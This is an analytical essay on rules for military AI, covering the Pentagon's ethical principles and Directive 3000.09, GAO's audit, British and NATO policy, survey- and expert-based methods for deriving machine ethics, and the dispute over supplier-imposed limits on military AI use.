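None of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI mentions civilians, targets or an enemy. The principles have to cover software that predicts when an engine needs servicing as well as software that finds tanks. The Pentagon relies on the law of war for rules on targeting and protecting civilians.

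In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, reaffirmed the principles in a memo and added six tenets for putting them into practice. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, buying and maintaining products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the AI workforce. The tenet on trust includes training, testing and real-time monitoring. Under the tenet on requirements, officials are to include responsible AI in the formal statement of what a system must do. This tenet affects a system's design most directly, because contractors build to that statement even if they never read the memo.

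A year later the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026. The Pathway grouped the efforts by tenet and assigned them to particular offices, which were to produce tools, processes and resources for each stage of a system's life. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would write the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies would carry it out. Officials told GAO that one of the first efforts they completed was designating or hiring people to lead the others.

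The Pathway also promised that building in ethics from the start would reduce hesitancy and let the department move faster. That is a good argument for persuading a busy programme office, but it leaves the procedures vulnerable if later leaders conclude that the procedures slow the department down.

### From a principle to a design requirement

"Governable" is the easiest principle to trace down to hardware and software. Directive 3000.09 does not mark which of its requirements implement which principle, but the wording here is close enough to match them:

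1. The principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
2. The directive requires an interface with clear procedures for trained operators to switch system functions on and off.
3. The armed service that develops the weapon designs this interface and certifies that the operators have had the training.
4. Before fielding, three senior officials verify that the procedures are there. They also check that testers have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
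5. The programme office turns all this into something a tester can measure. An invented example would be that one control must stop every engagement within two seconds, in at least 99 of 100 trials.

The programme office chose the two seconds in the last step, just as an engineer chose the 0.95 threshold for the imaginary drone in the first section. Whether two seconds is short enough depends on the weapon. A drone that dives on its target for ten seconds leaves the operator time to notice a mistake and press the button. A ship's defensive gun that fires 75 rounds a second would fire another 150 rounds after the operator pressed the button. A reviewer who checks only that a stop control exists would approve both weapons.

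An operator cannot switch off a drone that has lost its radio link. The directive covers such cases by requiring every weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement by itself. The principle of human control therefore leads to a rule for the machine, which a programmer can code because most of it can be applied using only a clock and the drone's position.

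### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of one model do not. The imaginary drone that hunts rocket launchers is therefore autonomous, even though a commander chose the target types, the area and the hours.

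Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend as much on tactics as on hardware. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch qualify if their crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew chose. If a crew fired the same missile into a valley where they expected to find tanks, the missile would be selecting the target, and it would be hard to call it semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions.

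Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each target, which would be nearly unworkable for a weapon that defends a base against a barrage of rockets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report on a revised targeting doctrine, cites a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be current practice, but the department could end it without changing the directive.

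The directive requires the department to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so a programme cannot satisfy the directive with a weapon that never fires. Arkin's governor puts more weight on restraint.

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they examine the design and plans to verify, for example, that the way the weapon selects and engages targets takes account of risks to everything that is not a target. Before fielding,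 they look for demonstrated results, including tests under realistic conditions with possible enemy interference, monitoring that can detect changes in the environment or the data, and a completed weapons review.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this approval:

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that the crew selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised interceptor that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | No | Local defence against objects, with an operator who can intervene |
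| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No | Defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle against objects |
| Automatic jammer that blocks an enemy radar | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Sentry gun that fires at anything moving | Yes | It may select people as targets |
| Drone that hunts two listed types of launcher | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defensive |
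| Autonomous cyber agent | Not applicable | The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |

The exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They still have to meet the human judgement standard and go through testing and the usual approvals for buying weapons. The exemptions make sense for defence against rockets, where the targets are objects and hesitation can get people killed. Supervision is the weak part of the exemptions. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operator stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, but only a realistic test would show whether a tired operator could do so.

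In urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The law of war and the human judgement standard still apply, but the waiver removes the senior-level check on compliance by someone outside the programme.

### The 2012 and 2023 versions, and the missing update

The department issued the first version on 21 November 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but the meaning has not changed because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

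The rewrite took effect on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The department added the five principles, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to advise the reviewers, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the text to reporters, told Breaking Defense (2023) and others that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The flow chart may matter more than it sounds, because officials who cannot tell whether a weapon needs approval may avoid the whole category or guess, and either way senior officials never judge the weapon.

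On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as work to come. No public copy of a new text has come to light since, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

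The definitions are the most likely part to change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the department to treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At present, a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then sends a crewed aircraft, is not obviously a weapon, although it may influence who dies more than the aircraft's computer does. A wider definition could bring such programs under the directive's testing rules, but those whose users formally select every target might still count as semi-autonomous and so avoid the senior review.

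### Britain and NATO

Britain's main procedures apply to AI rather than to autonomy. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the department, from office software to weapons. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each main part of the department has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. In the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers report on how they are putting the policy into practice.

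The British and American directives therefore cover different machines. A cyber agent that learns from data falls under JSP 936 but outside Directive 3000.09. A sentry gun that fires at any movement is plainly an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it is debatable whether it contains any AI. Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The British officers also report on their own department's work, whereas GAO answers to Congress and has less reason to be lenient.

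NATO's members agreed on six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five of them correspond closely to the Pentagon's, and the one on governability has almost the same wording. NATO added lawfulness, which commits members to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply. American forces must follow the law of war even without such a principle, but stating it helps an alliance whose members have ratified different treaties, even though NATO leaves each member to apply the principles to its own forces.

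### Whether general principles can constrain a machine

These lists contain no condition that a programmer could code. A computer cannot evaluate "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as true or false. One programme could set its drone to fire at 0.95 confidence and another at 0.7, and both could claim to be responsible and reliable. Critics conclude that such principles are too general to constrain a machine.

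Supporters answer that the principles constrain people, who then have to write the specific rules. The same wording must cover an interceptor with three seconds to act and a drone with two hours, and any number that suited one would be wrong for the other. Directive 3000.09 requires the under secretary for research and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to work together to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness if the officials do the work. GAO's review is the best public evidence on whether they have.

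GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. ExecutiveGov reports that most had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, four of the ten officials told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none of the requirements in those four projects matched the tenets, which would be worse than a partial mismatch. In either case, the gap is in the project requirements, where supporters of general principles expect the specific rules to be.

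The ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026. GAO did not choose them at random, so the result of four out of ten can't be generalized to the Pentagon as a whole. Even in a random sample of ten, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The survey shows that some projects had got this far without aligned requirements five years after the memo, but not how common this is or whether any machine behaved badly as a result.

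An official who does not know about monitoring may still work on a project that will have it, since some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The survey included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as for finding targets, so the monitoring that Directive 3000.09 requires before fielding would not apply to all of them. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field, which is what the procedures are meant to do. It would be worth asking the other four how hard they had looked for risks.

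Military Times reports that 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the department published it. The count includes tasks of different sizes, so the share of work remaining may not be 45 percent. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The working council meant to resolve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

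An approach that relies on people to answer for decisions works badly when their posts are vacant. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The tenets also have weak legal standing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, though the department had signalled that officials should implement them. Directive 3000.09 is binding department policy, but it covers only weapon systems.

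General wording also makes it easy for new leaders to change what a principle means without replacing it. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy describes responsible AI partly as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Nothing in the five principles from 2020 suggests this reading, but none of them forbids it. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the department's slow staffing and committee cycles unacceptable, a position that threatens procedures that depend on staff and committees.

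GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council, with defined roles and a schedule of meetings, and act on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

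## Taking the rules from people's moral judgements

Even a fully staffed Pentagon office would have to settle questions that the law leaves open. For example, no treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. In the designs described so far, somebody close to the project decides, such as the engineer who picked the 0.95 threshold or the team that drew up Arkin's table of acceptable harm.

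Some researchers would base the rules on surveys of people's moral judgements. Their best argument is that somebody's values will end up in the machine anyway, and a farmer who lives under the drone's flight path, a soldier who depends on it and a citizen who pays for it have more at stake than the programmer. Outsiders can also check and dispute a survey's results, which they can't do with a number that a contractor chose in private. Where lay people know too little, as in battlefield medicine, the same argument supports asking experts whom the users trust.

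Tolmeijer and colleagues call systems that learn from such data "bottom-up", and systems like Arkin's that start from a theory or a code of rules "top-down". They report that some authors would not let a machine act alone where people disagree about what is right. They reply that this gives up whatever good the machine could do and removes a reason to work through the disagreement. Their argument is weaker for a weapon, because it can hold fire.

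### The Martens Clause

The law of armed conflict itself refers to something like public opinion. As Human Rights Watch paraphrases the Martens Clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no international agreement covers a case. The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899 and first appeared in the preamble to a convention adopted there. States later put versions of it into the 1949 Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I.

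In a blog post for the ICRC (2017), Robert Sparrow set out three readings of the Martens Clause. They differ on what would follow if large majorities around the world opposed weapons that select people as targets. On the narrow reading, which powerful states have tended to prefer, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies, so this opposition would have no legal effect until states turned it into custom. On the moderate reading, a lawyer could cite the opposition to support one interpretation of an existing treaty rule over another. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often prefer, public conscience is itself a source of law, and the weapons might already be illegal.

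Sparrow doubts that polls can reveal the public conscience. The relevant public is the whole world, and nobody can reliably find out what most of the world thinks. Answers change with the wording of the question, and few people know enough about autonomous weapons for their answers to carry much weight. Opinion can also shift fast, which would leave the content of the law uncertain. He has similar doubts about experts, since many of them live in the countries that are developing the weapons and have close ties to the military.

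Sparrow's alternative is public deliberation. People who have to give reasons to others with different interests may focus less on their own advantage, and Sparrow thinks that conclusions reached this way have an authority that a count of opinions lacks. He calls the result "the public conscience", as distinct from "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of what individuals think. The idea is attractive but hard to program, because a debate may produce a reason for keeping weapons away from people but is unlikely to produce a numerical threshold such as 0.95.

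In August 2017, the ICRC held a meeting of independent experts that was closer to Sparrow's model than to a poll. The ICRC came away with the view that a weapon's user must intend something close to what the attack does, and that designing and activating the weapon is not enough. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that such considerations might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

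The clause can also be used only to argue for more restraint. It adds protection in cases the treaties do not cover, so a government whose voters want less cautious drones cannot use it to justify loosening a rule.

### The Moral Machine and the problem of counting

The largest attempt to collect moral judgements for machines was a website about self-driving cars, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die, for example two elderly pedestrians or two young passengers. Each session had thirteen such dilemmas, and the site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

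The researchers used respondents' choices to calculate how strongly they preferred to save characters with each characteristic. For youth, they subtracted the probability that respondents spared old characters from the probability that they spared young ones. The difference was 0.49, which means that respondents spared the young in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old. Respondents also strongly preferred to save people over animals and more lives over fewer. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

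These preferences are not yet a rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million of the site's visitors to build one:

1. Fit a model of each person's preferences to that person's answers.
2. Average the individual models into one that stands for the whole electorate.
3. When a new dilemma comes up, use the combined model to work out which option the electorate would vote for, and choose it.

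The same method could in principle produce rules for a weapon, but the survey would have to change a great deal. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, whereas a drone's software may give an 80 percent chance that a target is a launcher and a rough estimate of who is in the farmhouse. The visitors were also volunteers, and were younger, better educated and more often male than the populations they came from.

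Even a perfect sample would not settle how to count people's answers. Suppose a drone has found a rocket launcher beside a road with civilian traffic. It can strike now, or wait ten minutes for the road to clear and risk letting the launcher fire. Military lawyers have decided that either choice would be lawful. A hypothetical survey asks 10,000 people in three countries which they would prefer.

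| Country | People asked | Strike now | Wait | Share for striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 5,600 | 2,400 | 70% |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| C | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Each person counts equally | 10,000 | 6,300 | 3,700 | 63% |
| Each country counts equally | | | | 47% |

The same answers lead to different decisions depending on how they are combined. The drone strikes if every person counts equally, but waits if every country counts equally or casts a single vote. If the road is in country C, there is a case for asking only the people who use it, and 70 percent of them want the drone to wait. Someone still has to choose between these methods, and that person has as much influence over the machine as the engineer who picked 0.95.

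### Matching a machine to a trusted person

In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, copies the decisions of chosen people instead of averaging those of a crowd. At launch, DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people difficult scenarios, record the spread of their answers and see where an algorithm's answers fell within it. The first subject was battlefield triage, where experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first.

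The researchers measure attributes, which are stable tendencies in how someone makes decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues used four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is the tendency to rank patients by how much they are to blame for the situation, and affiliation focus is the tendency to favour one's own unit. The other two concern the medic's own safety and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

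Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, describes how its system uses such a profile. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option rated closest to the person's score. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 for merit focus, and the options are to treat a badly hurt thief, rated 0.1, or the less badly hurt man who tried to stop him, rated 0.95. The system would choose the second man for this medic, but the thief for a medic who scored 0.2. *ALIGN* (2025) reports a real case like this, in which an unadjusted model chose the thief because of his injuries and a model told to value "moral desert" chose the other man.

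To measure how well a system matches a person, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, turned each one's answers into a probability distribution and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

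The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A good match on this measure does not mean that the system agrees with the medic about particular patients. For example, if a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80 percent of cases and the worst injured in the rest, a system that flips a coin is at a distance of 0.07 from her. A system that always saves the most lives is further away, at 0.11, even though it agrees with her in 80 percent of cases and the coin agrees in only half. The real systems respond to the details of each case, so they should do better than a coin, but comparing choices patient by patient would be a more convincing test.

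Cohn and colleagues began with ten people, whose answers formed distinct clusters. They then tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics and found no significant link between how closely a system matched a person and how much that person trusted it. A third study added injury scores to make the scenarios clearer. In that study, a match predicted trust for the attribute of saving the most lives, but not for patients' later quality of life. After the team changed how it scored the attributes, the same data showed a link for both. This is encouraging, but the team should confirm the result on new participants because it rescored data it had already seen.

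McVay and colleagues provide some of that confirmation. They recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and had usable data from 64. A closer match was associated with more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, accounting for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, they picked the matched one 85 percent of the time, the figure Kitware gives as the goal for the programme's second phase. The two results are compatible because a forced choice counts slight and strong preferences the same.

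*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes trials of the same methods at two bases in October 2025. The medics reviewed decisions they believed were a colleague's and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. Kitware says the second phase extends to cyber security, where the trade-offs are between keeping data confidential, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running.

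A machine matched to a person is easy to update, because researchers can measure the attributes again if the medic's views change or a new medic takes over. But the medic's trust in the machine shows only that she recognises her own way of deciding. A medic who puts her own unit first will probably trust a machine that does the same, so her trust is not evidence that casualties from other units will get fair treatment.

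### Scoring ethical difficulty

DARPA's other programme tests machines instead of telling them what to do. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited companies to build benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. The contractors were to break down the Pentagon's five AI principles into things a computer can measure, in keeping with doctrine, the law and the rules of engagement. The benchmarks are therefore based on official policy, but people's moral judgements also influence them, through the experts who decide what makes a situation difficult and an outside group that advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

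The plan had two phases over 24 months. In the first, government testers would check how many situations a benchmark could handle and how much small changes in a scenario altered its scores. In the second, contractors would simplify the benchmark while keeping at least 90 percent of that coverage. DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors in December and stressed that the programme was not building weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

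*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark from a team that includes the ASIMOV contractor Kitware. It divides the five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observations that software can score as pass or fail in a simulation. One observation might be whether the drone detected a vehicle in at least half the camera frames that showed it.

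Each observation has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which the team reads from a table. In the example for detecting vehicles, the factors are the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest factor sets the difficulty of the whole trial. This keeps a drone from earning a high score because of one hard condition, but it can also understate a trial's difficulty. A flight at noon through the thickest fog in the table counts as difficulty 10, because noon is the easiest time of day, so a drone that misses a vehicle on that flight appears to have failed an easy test.

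Scores at the higher levels of the hierarchy combine those below. Each score is the lowest difficulty among the observations that the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share that it passed. In one worked example, the drone passes three observations with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest of the three, which raises its score to 50 but lowers the confidence to about 67 percent. The average over both runs is 40 with 83 percent confidence, so a buyer who looked only at the score would rate the drone higher than if it had passed every observation in both runs.

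Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter in 215 versions of a scenario where it searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The drone classified civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at refraining from marking targets near civilians, even in easy versions. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

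An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the drone recognised the bystanders and marked the targets anyway. The benchmark could also help when rules change. If a government required drones to keep further away from civilians, engineers could edit the relevant observation and rerun the same scenarios. But experts must do a lot of work each time they break down the principles, and no simulation can show whether a real off switch works.

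A benchmark with many measures also needs weights. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, proposed calculating these weights from the simulations. A commander would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the final options, but nobody would set the weights while the simulations ran. They assume that a measure matters more if it helps to distinguish between courses of action. They accept that casualties should therefore count for less if they were high in every scenario. But high casualties in every scenario would give a planner good reason to look for other scenarios.

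One of their formulas also seems to work against this premise. For each measure, it converts the variances under the different courses of action into shares, and it gives more weight to measures whose shares have higher entropy. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, which is when Akay and colleagues say the weight should be low. Suppose there are two courses of action. The risk to troops varies equally under both, so its shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and its entropy is 1. Harm to civilians varies much more under one of them, with shares of 0.125 and 0.875 and an entropy of about 0.54. The formula then gives 65 percent of the weight to the risk to troops and 35 percent to harm to civilians, although under the premise harm to civilians should get the larger weight.

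### What surveys on autonomous weapons have found

None of these methods measures whether people want autonomous weapons at all. The polling company Ipsos has surveyed adults in many countries on this, and reported the third round in *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos told respondents that such weapons would choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike today's drones, and asked how they felt about the use of these weapons in war.

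| Ipsos survey | Countries | Oppose | Support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Late 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the last two rounds of the survey, and nearly 19,000 people took part in each. About two thirds of the opponents in both rounds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Ipsos did the interviews online, so respondents in poorer countries were probably more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The averages give each country the same weight whatever its population, which is also the method that led to the decision that the imaginary drone should wait.

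A smaller survey came closer to asking the people who might be attacked. The Open Roboethics Initiative (2015), in *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, questioned about 1,000 volunteers from 54 countries. If their own country went to war, 71 percent would rather it used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones. Sixty percent would also rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. The volunteers had sought out a survey on robot ethics, so they were hardly typical.

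Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 to reporters, thought such questions left out too much. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he reported two experiments that presented Americans with different military situations. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when other countries or armed groups might develop them, and people were much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

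Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three possible reasons for opposition to autonomous weapons on a large sample of Americans. Opinions depended heavily on whether respondents believed that the weapons made more mistakes than systems with human operators. The study found limited evidence that people objected because death by machine is undignified. This fits poorly with the Ipsos answers, in which the moral objection was the most popular. People may pick a principle from a list and still care more about mistakes when they judge a particular weapon.

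Officers and cadets have doubts too. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed nearly 1,000 future officers in Australia for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* and found that most were reluctant to serve alongside fully autonomous weapons. In *AI and the Future of Warfare*, Paul Lushenko (2023) found that officers at American war colleges could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them.

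### Whether these are changes of belief

Hanna's ethical life cycle assumes that beliefs change over time. Opposition in the Ipsos series rose from 56 to 62 percent, but the list of countries also changed. The last rise, from 61 to 62 percent, is weak evidence of changing beliefs, because adding two countries where 76 percent are opposed to the previous 26 would produce it without anybody changing their mind. The earlier rise, from 56 to 61 percent, is harder to explain this way. If Ipsos had simply added three countries to the original 23, about 99 percent of people in the new ones would have had to be opposed. Some opinions probably did change between 2017 and 2018, although differences in wording or in the people recruited could also have contributed.

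A survey would have to question the same people again to show that individuals had changed their beliefs. The In the Moment researchers expect little change of this kind, because Cohn and colleagues treat decision-making attributes as stable traits that people express differently in different situations. Their three studies took place within twelve months, which is too short a period to test this. The Ipsos series ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made attack drones a familiar sight in the news.

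Differences between countries are much clearer. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 78 percent of respondents in Turkey opposed the weapons, compared with 52 percent in the United States, and in India more people supported them than opposed them. The Moral Machine's regional groups also differed, though on a different kind of question. These results support Hanna's claim that countries will want different rules, but not his claim that one country's rules will go out of date.

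The experiments give the best evidence because they randomly assign people to different questions. But they show that answers depend on the situation described, which isn't the same as a change of values. Someone who supports a weapon only when it protects soldiers may have held that view for twenty years, and a machine rule could include that condition from the start. It would be a problem if two descriptions of the same situation produced different answers, because the rule would then depend on the questionnaire's wording.

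Surveys give little evidence of how soldiers and civilians differ, because those of officers and those of the public mostly asked different questions. Charli Carpenter's 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?*, asked both groups the same question and found 55 percent opposed overall, with the strongest opposition among active-duty troops. But only about one in 200 American adults is on active duty, so a representative sample of that size would include about five of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, but it measures how far they rely on automated advice, which may not reflect whether they approve of autonomous weapons.

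These surveys all ask whether to have the weapons or when to use them. A programmer could not learn from them how high a drone's confidence level should be before it fires at a lorry.

### When most people are wrong

The most serious objection to taking rules from opinion is that the majority may approve of something terrible. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described an imaginary war to a sample of Americans. Close to 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike expected to kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers from dying in an invasion. An attack meant to shock Iran into surrender by killing its civilians would flagrantly violate the principle of distinction.

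Using trusted experts' judgements doesn't remove the problem. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, including enemy ones. A medic who gives strong weight to merit or affiliation would break this rule by treating a comrade ahead of a more badly wounded enemy, and a machine that copied her would break it too. McVay and colleagues measure these tendencies without recommending them, but an army that used the method would need to decide which of them a machine may copy. Experiments on proportionality have found that experts can also disagree about lawful choices.

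Defenders of surveys reply that the machine would first discard every option the law forbids, and only then use people's preferences to choose among the rest. In the triage case, the rule on medical need would determine the order of treatment whenever one patient is in greater danger, and the medic's profile would matter only for questions such as whether to search for more casualties. In the imaginary war, the machine would discard the nuclear strike before the vote.

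This works for prohibitions clear enough to code, but the order of the two steps is essential, because a system that combined legal and popular considerations into one score could let a large enough majority outweigh the law. The reply is weaker for proportionality, where the floor is itself a judgement about how much harm is excessive. If the programmers also used a survey to settle that judgement, public opinion would set the limit meant to restrain it.

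The floor also doesn't change whose judgements are collected. An army that surveys its own public asks the people its drones protect, but leaves out most of those who live near the targets, because they are citizens of another country. In the Moment has the same gap on a smaller scale, since its profiles come from medics and not from the wounded.

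## Setting limits that one government cannot change alone

Foreigners who live near a drone's targets depend for protection on the law of armed conflict and on any stricter rules that the attacking government chooses to keep. Some companies and many states want to add limits that no single government can lift. A company can write them into a contract or train them into its software, and states can agree on them in a treaty. The Pentagon has rejected limits set by suppliers, and its dispute over them with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has reached two American courts.

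### The case for government authority

An elected government answers for its wars. If a drone kills a family, Congress can question the defence secretary, a court martial can try the officer who launched it, and voters can replace the president. None of them can replace the head of the company that wrote the software. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must therefore remain with officials accountable to the president and the public. The institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in one of the two cases.

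The brief also argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Suppose an air defence unit uses a model to sort incoming aircraft from decoys, and the supplier decides in the second week of a war that this breaches its terms. Even if the supplier is right, the unit loses the tool while under attack. Not every supplier would use such a veto to protect civilians, either. One might refuse to help defend a country because it had a large customer on the other side.

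Accountability to voters gives foreigners less protection. Most Americans in the survey about an imaginary war with Iran approved of a nuclear strike on civilians, so a president who ordered one might not lose the next election. Voters also can't punish a government for loosening the rules if they never hear about it.

### "Any lawful use" and NSPM-11

The Pentagon made this position its policy on 9 January 2026. In a memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 8 July. The memo doesn't define the phrase. Defense One (2026) interpreted it to mean that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, rather than a special, higher one.

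The human judgement standard in Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" accepts whatever the law permits, including uses that the directive rules out today and might allow next year. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is nearly the opposite of a supplier's reason for holding a product back.

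In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went beyond contract terms to limit what suppliers are able to do. Section 2 directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves it unclear whether approval could also permit a supplier to keep an off switch. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), suggests that it could, because it applies the condition of prior approval to disabling and degrading as well.

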